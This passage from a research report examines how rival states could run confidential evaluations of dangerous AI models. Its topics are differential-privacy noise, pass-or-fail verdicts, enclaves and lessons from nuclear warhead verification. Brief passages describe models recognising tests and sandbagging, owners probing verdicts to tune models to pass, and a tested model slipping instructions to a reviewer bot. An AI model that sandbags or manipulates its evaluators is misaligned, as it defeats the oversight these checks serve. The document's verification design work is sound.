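Most retests give the expected result. For researchers who reuse reserved data, Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that uses little of the privacy budget on such results. An evaluator could adapt it by giving the owner a set of practice items similar to the secret ones. The enclave would then follow these steps:

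1. Choose a threshold, such as a gap of 10 points, and add noise to it.
2. Score each submitted model on the practice items and on the secret items.
3. Add fresh noise to the threshold and compare it with the gap between the two scores.
4. If the gap is smaller, release the practice score, which the owner could have calculated alone.
5. If the gap is larger, release the secret score with noise, deduct one from the budget of surprises and draw new noise for the threshold.
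6. Stop when the budget runs out.

In the fourth step, the owner learns only that the two scores are close. Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on 10,000 reserved records with random labels, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. When a simulated researcher reused the records in the ordinary way to select features, the reported accuracy rose above 63%. With Thresholdout, it stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. They used less noise than their proof requires, so the experiment shows that the method worked in that case, but not that the formal guarantee held.

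Fifty items are far too few for Thresholdout. Its total ε is 2B/(σn), where B is the budget of surprises, n is the number of secret items and σ sets the amount of noise. With n = 50, B = 1 and ε = 1, σ has to be 0.04. The released score would be off by about 5.7 points, which is tolerable, but the noise in the comparison would have a standard deviation of 25 points. A model with the same score on both sets would have a 31% chance of triggering a false surprise, which would use up the whole budget. Dwork and colleagues' accuracy theorem would require about 1.1 million items to keep errors below 10 points over 20 submissions with 95% confidence, though they do not intend its constants for direct use.

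Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that the permitted number of uses grows roughly with the square of the number of reserved records. He recommends the Ladder, the score-reporting method described earlier, as more accurate for leaderboards.

Thresholdout is built on the sparse vector technique, a simpler option if the parties only need an alert when a score reaches a threshold. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) describes its basic form. The program adds noise to the threshold, adds fresh noise to each score, and reports only whether the noisy score reaches the noisy threshold, stopping at the first one that does. Reports of "below" use no additional budget, however many there are.

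An evaluator could use this to retest each update of a model it expects to stay below a danger level. With a total ε of 1, the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 6.3 items, compared with 28 items for the noise in each of 20 ordinary scores. But the largest of 20 random errors is often much bigger than a typical one. If all 20 versions scored exactly 10 items below the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 57%.

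The formal limit on the error is no more encouraging. According to a theorem in *Clustering Algorithms for the Centralized and Local Models* (2017), all k comparisons are accurate, with probability 1 − β, to within:

(8/ε) × ln(2k/β)

For 20 comparisons, 95% confidence and ε = 1, this is 53 items, which is more than the whole test contains. On a 1,000-item test, 53 items would be about 5 percentage points.

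Reviewers of the enclave's code also need to check that it implements a version of the technique with a valid proof. *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (2015) shows that one family of variants is not differentially private for any finite ε. Their designers had claimed that the privacy loss did not depend on the number of alarms, and other researchers had already used the variants in several applications.

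### Themes and weights

The guarantee protects single items, but a rival state may care more about which subjects the test covers. Suppose S and S′ differ in 12 virology items. Replacing one item can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε, so replacing all 12, one at a time, can change it by up to e^(12ε). At ε = 1 that factor is about 163,000, which is practically no protection. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, list this property, called group privacy, among the basic consequences of the definition.

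The earlier method of comparing two versions of a model therefore still works. In that example, the complete model scored 40 and the version without virology scored 28. Adding noise at ε = 1 to both scores raises the standard error of the difference from 4.5 items to 4.9 in the worst case, and from 2.2 to 3.0 if only ten items in each run are uncertain. With ten uncertain items, the owner can still estimate that between 6 and 18 items depend on virology.

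To protect all 12 items together at ε = 1, the enclave would have to use ε = 1/12 for a single score, which adds noise of 17 items, or 34 points. This would also require knowing the size of the biggest theme in advance.

*Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) warns that ε gets most of the attention, although other decisions, such as what counts as a record, also determine how strong the protection is. Ted gives an example from Google, which shared data on people's movements with researchers at ε = 0.66. That guarantee applied to one person's trips between two particular places in one week. The published paper did not make this explicit, so readers could have thought the guarantee covered everything about a person.

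Noise that protects test items does not protect the model's weights. If the parties treated the whole model as the record, replacing it could change the score from 0 to 50, and noise at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of 71 items. That much noise would hide the score the evaluator wants to measure, so the parties have to rely on the output budget to protect the weights.

### Who draws the noise

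If the enclave draws new noise for every run, an owner can submit the same model repeatedly and average the scores. After 20 runs at ε = 1, the noise in the average falls from 1.4 items to 0.3. The enclave can prevent this by calculating the noise from a secret key and the hash of the weights, so that the same model always gets the same noise. LinkedIn uses a similar method for marketers who query data about its users. Ted reports that a query repeated on the same day gets the same answer, and that each query uses an ε of 0.15, with a monthly cap of 34.9 per analyst.

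An owner could get around fixed noise by changing one weight in its last decimal place. This would change the hash, so the enclave would draw new noise for effectively the same model. Using the same noise for all of an owner's models would be worse, because the owner could subtract one score from another and cancel the noise exactly. The enclave should therefore draw new noise for each changed file and count each draw against a fixed total ε.

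Both parties also have to trust the source of the random numbers. An owner who can predict the noise can subtract it, and an evaluator who can choose it can turn a pass into a fail. The processor can generate the random numbers, but the parties then depend on the company that made it. Trask and colleagues consider some trust in the manufacturer unavoidable, since nobody outside the company can rebuild the lowest layers of its software. A state might still hesitate if the manufacturer is based in a rival country.

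It is better for each party to upload a secret random number and for the enclave to combine the two into the key. If neither party can see the other's number first, the key is unpredictable as long as at least one of them chose its number at random. Because the key and the weights determine the noise, a host that switches off the enclave cannot get a different verdict by demanding another run with the same key.

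Even if the noise is perfectly random, a government can reject a verdict that the noise might have reversed. Attestation can confirm which program drew the noise, but revealing the noise value would also reveal the exact score. The parties could agree in advance to retest with new items whenever the noisy score is within three items of the pass mark. At ε = 1, a model that truly reached the pass mark would then have at most a 2.5% chance of an outright fail. The drawback is that a third possible result, "retest", would let the owner infer that its model was probably close to the mark. A government that faces serious restrictions may also not accept even a 2.5% chance of an undeserved fail.

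### Use in practice

No AI benchmark or confidential evaluation is publicly known to use differential privacy to protect its questions. Ted's main list of differential privacy deployments covers Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, the US Census Bureau and others, and all of them protect people, businesses or their activities. The closest is a LinkedIn system that helps measure bias in the company's AI features, but it uses ε = 4.5 to protect LinkedIn's users.

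Tlaie and Farrell recommend differential privacy for the results of remote model evaluations, but they do not propose a value of ε or work through a case. Beers and Toner list it among the technologies that OpenMined draws on, but they do not mention noise in their account of the 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. That trial used five questions, so noise at ε = 1 would have added an error of 28 points. In the 2026 pilot with Google, AVERI's staff judged the answers themselves, so the enclave had no automatic score to add noise to.

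Organisers of ordinary benchmarks have had little reason to add noise. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence that contestants had substantially adapted their models to the reused test data. For language models, *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) treats contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data, as a much larger risk than it was for earlier image models. Adding noise to scores does not prevent contamination, so organisers hide the questions or keep changing them.

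In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues review economic models in which random scoring discourages developers from tailoring their models to a test. They count a hidden test set that changes between submissions as random scoring, since the same model can then get different results. For a 50-item test, replacing the items is also the more practical choice, because new questions do not add noise to the score and each set starts with an unused privacy budget.

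## Result formats that disclose only what an agreement needs

An agreement about dangerous models usually depends on one question, such as whether a model is capable enough to need restrictions. Detailed scores answer that question but also give each party information it does not need. The parties can agree on a less detailed result instead of adding noise to a detailed one.

### Formats and the decisions they allow

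The table compares six ways to report a 50-item test of a dangerous ability.

| Format | What the evaluator learns about the model | What the owner would learn about the test | What an agreement can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether it reached the limit | Almost nothing from one verdict | Whether a restriction applies |
| Three bands | Whether it is close to the limit | Slightly more | Whether to test again |
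| Total score | How far it is from the limit | The mix of subjects, by comparing versions | How strict a restriction should be |
| Subscores | Its strong and weak subjects | The topics | Which abilities to restrict |
| Redacted excerpts | How it handled a few items | The gist of those items | Whether a particular grade was right |
| Full transcripts | How it reasons | Nearly every question | Most disputes about the test |

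Redacting the questions does little to protect the test. An owner who reads an answer about closing the valves on a gas pipeline can guess the question. Excerpts and transcripts should therefore go only to the evaluator, who already knows the questions.

An agreement can often avoid subscores too. If it restricts biological and cyber abilities separately, the enclave can output one verdict for each. Two verdicts carry at most 2 bits, while two subscores on 25 items each can carry up to 9.4 bits.

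### The error rate of a single verdict

Suppose a model fails if it answers 10 or more of the 50 questions correctly. The parties chose this limit to catch models with a true rate of at least 20%, meaning that they could answer at least 20% of all possible questions of this kind. A model with a true rate of 15% averages 7.5 correct answers, but a lucky draw of questions can bring it to 10. The probability is:

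chance of failing = sum, for k from 10 to 50, of C(50, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(50 − k) ≈ 21%

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 50. The model fails about one time in five, even though its true rate is below the limit. The table gives the same calculation for other models.

| True rate | Chance of failing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 15% | 21% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 25% | 84% |
| 30% | 96% |

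A model with a true rate of 25%, which the agreement should restrict, passes 16% of the time. Small differences in the agreement's wording change these error rates. If models fail only with more than 10 correct answers, the 15% model fails 12% of the time, but the 25% model passes 26% of the time.

Total scores depend on luck just as much, but a reader can account for it. A score of 10 is consistent with a true rate between about 11% and 33%, and a score of 40 with one between about 67% and 89%. Someone who sees only "fail" cannot tell a borderline model from a very capable one.

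Three bands solve much of this problem. Suppose 6 or fewer correct answers is a pass, 14 or more is a fail, and anything in between leads to a retest with new questions. The 15% model then fails outright only 1.3% of the time, and the 25% model passes outright 1.9% of the time. But about six in ten runs of either model lead to a retest. The parties could also use a longer test. With 200 items and a limit of 40, the 15% model fails about 3% of the time and the 25% model passes about 4% of the time.

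### Finding a score from repeated verdicts

A recipient who can change the limit and ask again can work out the exact score (37 in this example) by binary search, the halving method that the dishonest millionaire used.

| Limit | Did the model reach it? | Totals still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Yes | 26 to 50 |
| 39 | No | 26 to 38 |
| 33 | Yes | 33 to 38 |
| 36 | Yes | 36 to 38 |
| 37 | Yes | 37 or 38 |
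| 38 | No | 37 |

Someone who receives pass/fail verdicts at different score limits can work out a model's exact score. For a 50-item test, six verdicts are always enough if the model gives the same answers each time and each limit is chosen using the earlier verdicts. The parties should therefore write the limit into the code they approve before the run, and count any verdict on a new limit as a further release of information.

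If the limit is fixed, an owner can run a similar search by changing the model. Companies save many copies of a model during training. If an owner has 1,000 copies, each a little more capable than the one before, it needs only ten verdicts to find the most capable copy that passes, barring errors due to chance. This works even if the evaluator keeps the limit secret, as the US government does for cyberattacks. The owner then knows how much ability it must hide or remove to pass. The defence, as with scores, is to test only models that the owner intends to use or release.

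### Who receives the result, and when

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype in which the enclave releases a single combined result to a public log. A signature ties the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Anyone can read the log, so neither party has to rely on the other to report the result. A customer can also check later that the model they are using is the one that got the published result.

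Rival states may prefer to keep the result between themselves, in which case it matters who receives it first. If the owner learns first that the model failed, it could use the model before the restriction starts or, if it also hosts the enclave, switch the enclave off and blame a fault. An evaluator that sees the failing result first could leak it before the owner can dispute it.

The enclave can encrypt a copy of the result for each party and send both at a preset time, but the host controls the network and could block one of them. A neutral organisation could receive both encrypted copies and forward them together, without being able to read either. The host could still block the whole delivery, but then neither party would have the result.

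### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Weapons laboratories have worked on one-bit results since the late 1980s. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, explain that existing treaties count missiles, submarines and bombers, and attribute a number of warheads to each. A treaty that limited the warheads themselves would require inspectors to confirm that a closed container held a real one, without learning its design. An information barrier is meant to make this possible:

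1. A detector records the radiation that passes through the container.
2. A processor in a sealed case calculates the properties the parties have agreed to check.
3. The processor compares them with agreed values.
4. A green light indicates a pass and a red light a fail. Nothing else leaves the case.

The attribute method, one of two main ways to choose what to compare, checks general properties. Russian scientists, with American support, designed a system that checked whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. An American system shown to Russian officials in 2000 checked six attributes.

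The template method compares each warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system that compares only 16 numbers, each a count of gamma rays in one energy range. Inspectors first have to find a genuine reference, perhaps by picking a warhead at random from deployed missiles. Somebody also has to protect the reference or its secret measurements between inspections.

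Yan and Glaser report that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes. In the 2012 conference paper *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out that with attributes, the host knows the thresholds, so it knows exactly which ways of removing material would go undetected. But attributes make the equipment easier to check, because both sides can test it on material that is not secret. The Russian system's designers demonstrated it in 2009 on known plutonium samples. The parties to a confidential evaluation could do the same by first running the sealed test on a public model. The evaluator can compute the correct verdict on its own computers and check that the enclave gives the same one.

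### The zero-knowledge proposal

An information barrier measures the secret and then hides it. The host has to trust that the electronics do not leak, and the inspector has to trust that they do not show a green light for a fake. To avoid measuring the secret at all, Glaser and colleagues borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which is a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

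Suppose Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles. If the two buckets match in every pair he counts, Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the totals. Equal totals indicate that the bags held the same number, but Bob cannot work out how many marbles came from the bags. If Alice had put unequal numbers in one pair to hide a difference between the bags, there would have been only a one in ten chance that Bob left that pair uncounted.

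In the warhead version, neutrons replace the marbles. The fuller proposal is *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers. The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The host secretly loads two sets of detectors with the negative of the reference warhead's neutron image. Where the warhead lets through many neutrons, the detectors start with a low count, and where it lets through few, they start with a high one.
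2. The inspector chooses at random which set to place behind the reference and which behind the item under inspection.
3. A neutron source shines through both objects, and each detector adds the new neutrons to its starting count.
4. The inspector reads the detectors. If the item matches the reference, the image and its negative cancel out and both sets show a uniform count. If it does not match, a pattern appears.

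A host with a fake warhead could load one set with the negative of the fake, but would have to guess where the inspector would put that set. The host has a 50% chance of guessing right in one round and about a 3% chance of guessing right in five rounds in a row. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

In the 2012 paper's computer simulations, the comparison detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and distinguished plutonium metal from lead and from plutonium dioxide. The protection applies only to honest hosts, since the pattern from a mismatched item reveals how it differs from the reference. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) proposes another system that can check an object's shape and composition while protecting the measurement without electronics or software.

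### How far the comparison with warheads holds

The template method has a close counterpart for AI models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that an enclave hash the weights and code during the evaluation, and that inspectors compare this hash with one from the model in use. A hash does not need the same protection as a warhead's measurements, because nobody can calculate the weights from it. But even the smallest update to the model changes the hash, so the two no longer match. The paper suggests keeping secure records of each change, which could show that a new version differs only slightly from the tested one.

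The hash shows that the tested model is the one in use, but not whether it is dangerous. A capability limit is more like an attribute, and here the comparison with warheads is much weaker. A host can shield or replace plutonium, but cannot make it emit less radiation during an inspection. A model may recognise that it is being tested and can deliberately answer badly. Picking warheads at random helps inspectors find fakes, but picking copies of a model at random does not help, because every copy behaves the same way.

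A model's score also depends on the evaluator's prompts and tools, whereas the amount of plutonium in a container does not depend on the inspector's skill. Only the host has a secret to protect in a warhead inspection, so British and Norwegian scientists could build an information barrier together and study every part of it. Rival states cannot write a model test together in the same way if the test has to stay secret.

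### When a bare verdict is wrong

The most serious objection to one-bit results is that an evaluator who sees only the verdict cannot tell if the test went wrong. Evaluators read transcripts to check whether a tool was broken, the model was sandbagging, or better prompts would have drawn out more ability. These problems usually lower the score, so if an agreement restricts high-scoring models, a faulty test will tend to clear dangerous models. A longer test reduces errors due to chance, but not errors caused by these problems.

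A score alone does not show how many answers were unreadable or how much the result varies between runs, and both mattered in Schnabl and colleagues' own tests. They tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions from the general knowledge test MMLU. In the enclave it scored 51.4%, or 57.4% excluding answers that the grading program could not read. About one answer in ten was therefore unreadable. Two runs outside the enclave gave 52.6% and 48.6%, and they attribute the differences to randomness in the model's choice of words. With a limit of 50%, the verdict would have differed between runs of the same model.

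The uncompressed model scored 58.9%, while Llama's published score, with five worked examples in the prompt, is 66.7%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompting. None of this involved deception, and a pass-or-fail result would not have revealed these details.

Scher and Thiergart add that there may be undiscovered ways of drawing out a model's abilities. They think it may be impossible to prove that a test has drawn out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced model.

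Nuclear inspectors have had similar difficulties with limited information. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes an information barrier that can confirm in a laboratory whether plutonium is weapons grade. The two countries say the challenge now is to interpret its pass or fail result for an unknown object in the field. In a 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors visited a British site that represented a foreign weapons laboratory. The hosts would not describe how the container was built or provide building plans. The inspectors could not judge whether the hosts might fake a measurement, and they left with an incomplete picture of the site.

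### Reviewing the transcripts inside the enclave

The enclave can check for simple faults without releasing any text. For example, the approved code can count unreadable answers, failed tool calls and answers cut off at the length limit. If the total exceeds a preset threshold, the enclave marks the run invalid and gives no verdict. A 2% threshold would have invalidated Schnabl and colleagues' run, in which about 10% of the answers were unreadable.

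Counts cannot show whether a model was sandbagging, so a reviewer has to read the answers. Baker and colleagues compare three kinds of reviewer. Fixed programs leak the least, but their designers have to foresee every problem. People can follow up on what they find, but they remember what they read, so the parties might have to isolate them physically. AI agents could also adapt their tests, and the parties could erase their memory afterwards. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it was unclear when such agents would be capable and reliable enough.

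Scher and Thiergart propose a jointly built "evaluations bot" that could retrain and probe a model inside the enclave and release only a conclusion. Both states would have to trust the bot, although each would have a reason to build in a bias. The model under test could also put instructions to the bot in its answers. The states could reduce both risks by each supplying a reviewer and accepting a pass only if both reviewers agree. Disagreements would go to people for further review.

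The people who review transcripts could come from a neutral organisation. Baker and colleagues expect states to trust a third party more readily than a rival, but warn that it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. The same arrangement could work for reviewing transcripts.

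### Disclosure that widens after a dispute

Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly start by releasing very little information. Schnabl and colleagues specify one combined result. Baker and colleagues describe a range from a yes or no to full intermediate results. In between, reviewers might receive a fixed amount of extra information, such as which of the owner's declarations need a closer look. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the approved program let a test run the model but not read individual weights. They warn that even a few kilobytes could contain an algorithm or a small amount of training data.

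If the evidence is unclear, they propose that the verifier take increasingly intrusive steps. It first asks for an explanation, then investigates the doubtful activity more closely. Next it can ask for more detailed test results, and then for permission to let people inspect the material directly, beginning with the owner's employees. In an extreme case, it could demand that the owner switch off some of its computers during the investigation.

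A confidential evaluation would need a different order, because the transcripts contain the evaluator's questions and the owner's employees should not read them. The owner's staff can instead check that the model loaded properly and ran with its usual settings, while the evaluator's staff read a sample of the answers. A dispute could then go through these stages:

1. The enclave releases the fault counts and the total score to the evaluator.
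2. The evaluator reads a few transcripts that the enclave has picked at random.
3. Neutral reviewers read all the transcripts at an isolated site.
4. The parties repeat the test with new questions.

The sample in the second stage has to be large enough to contain an example of the fault. If 5 of 50 answers are faulty, a random sample of five has a 42% chance of including at least one, and a sample of twenty has a 93% chance. Twenty answers are still fewer than the 50 suggested earlier as a safeguard against distillation.

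Either party might start a dispute just to get more information. An evaluator who wanted training data could dispute every pass, so the agreement should limit the number of disputes and count any text released in a dispute against the output budget. An owner who disputes a fail should get a neutral review or a retest, but should never be shown the questions.

The parties should settle these rules before the first test. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that improvised inspections are unlikely to be worth much, because a cautious host will impose heavy restrictions on them. The enclave also has to encrypt and save the transcripts before it shuts down. If each party holds half of the key, neither can read the transcripts alone, but either can block a review by withholding its half. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may take a refusal to cooperate as a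 sign of a violation. An AI agreement could similarly treat an owner's refusal to provide its half as a fail, and keep a pass valid if the evaluator refuses.
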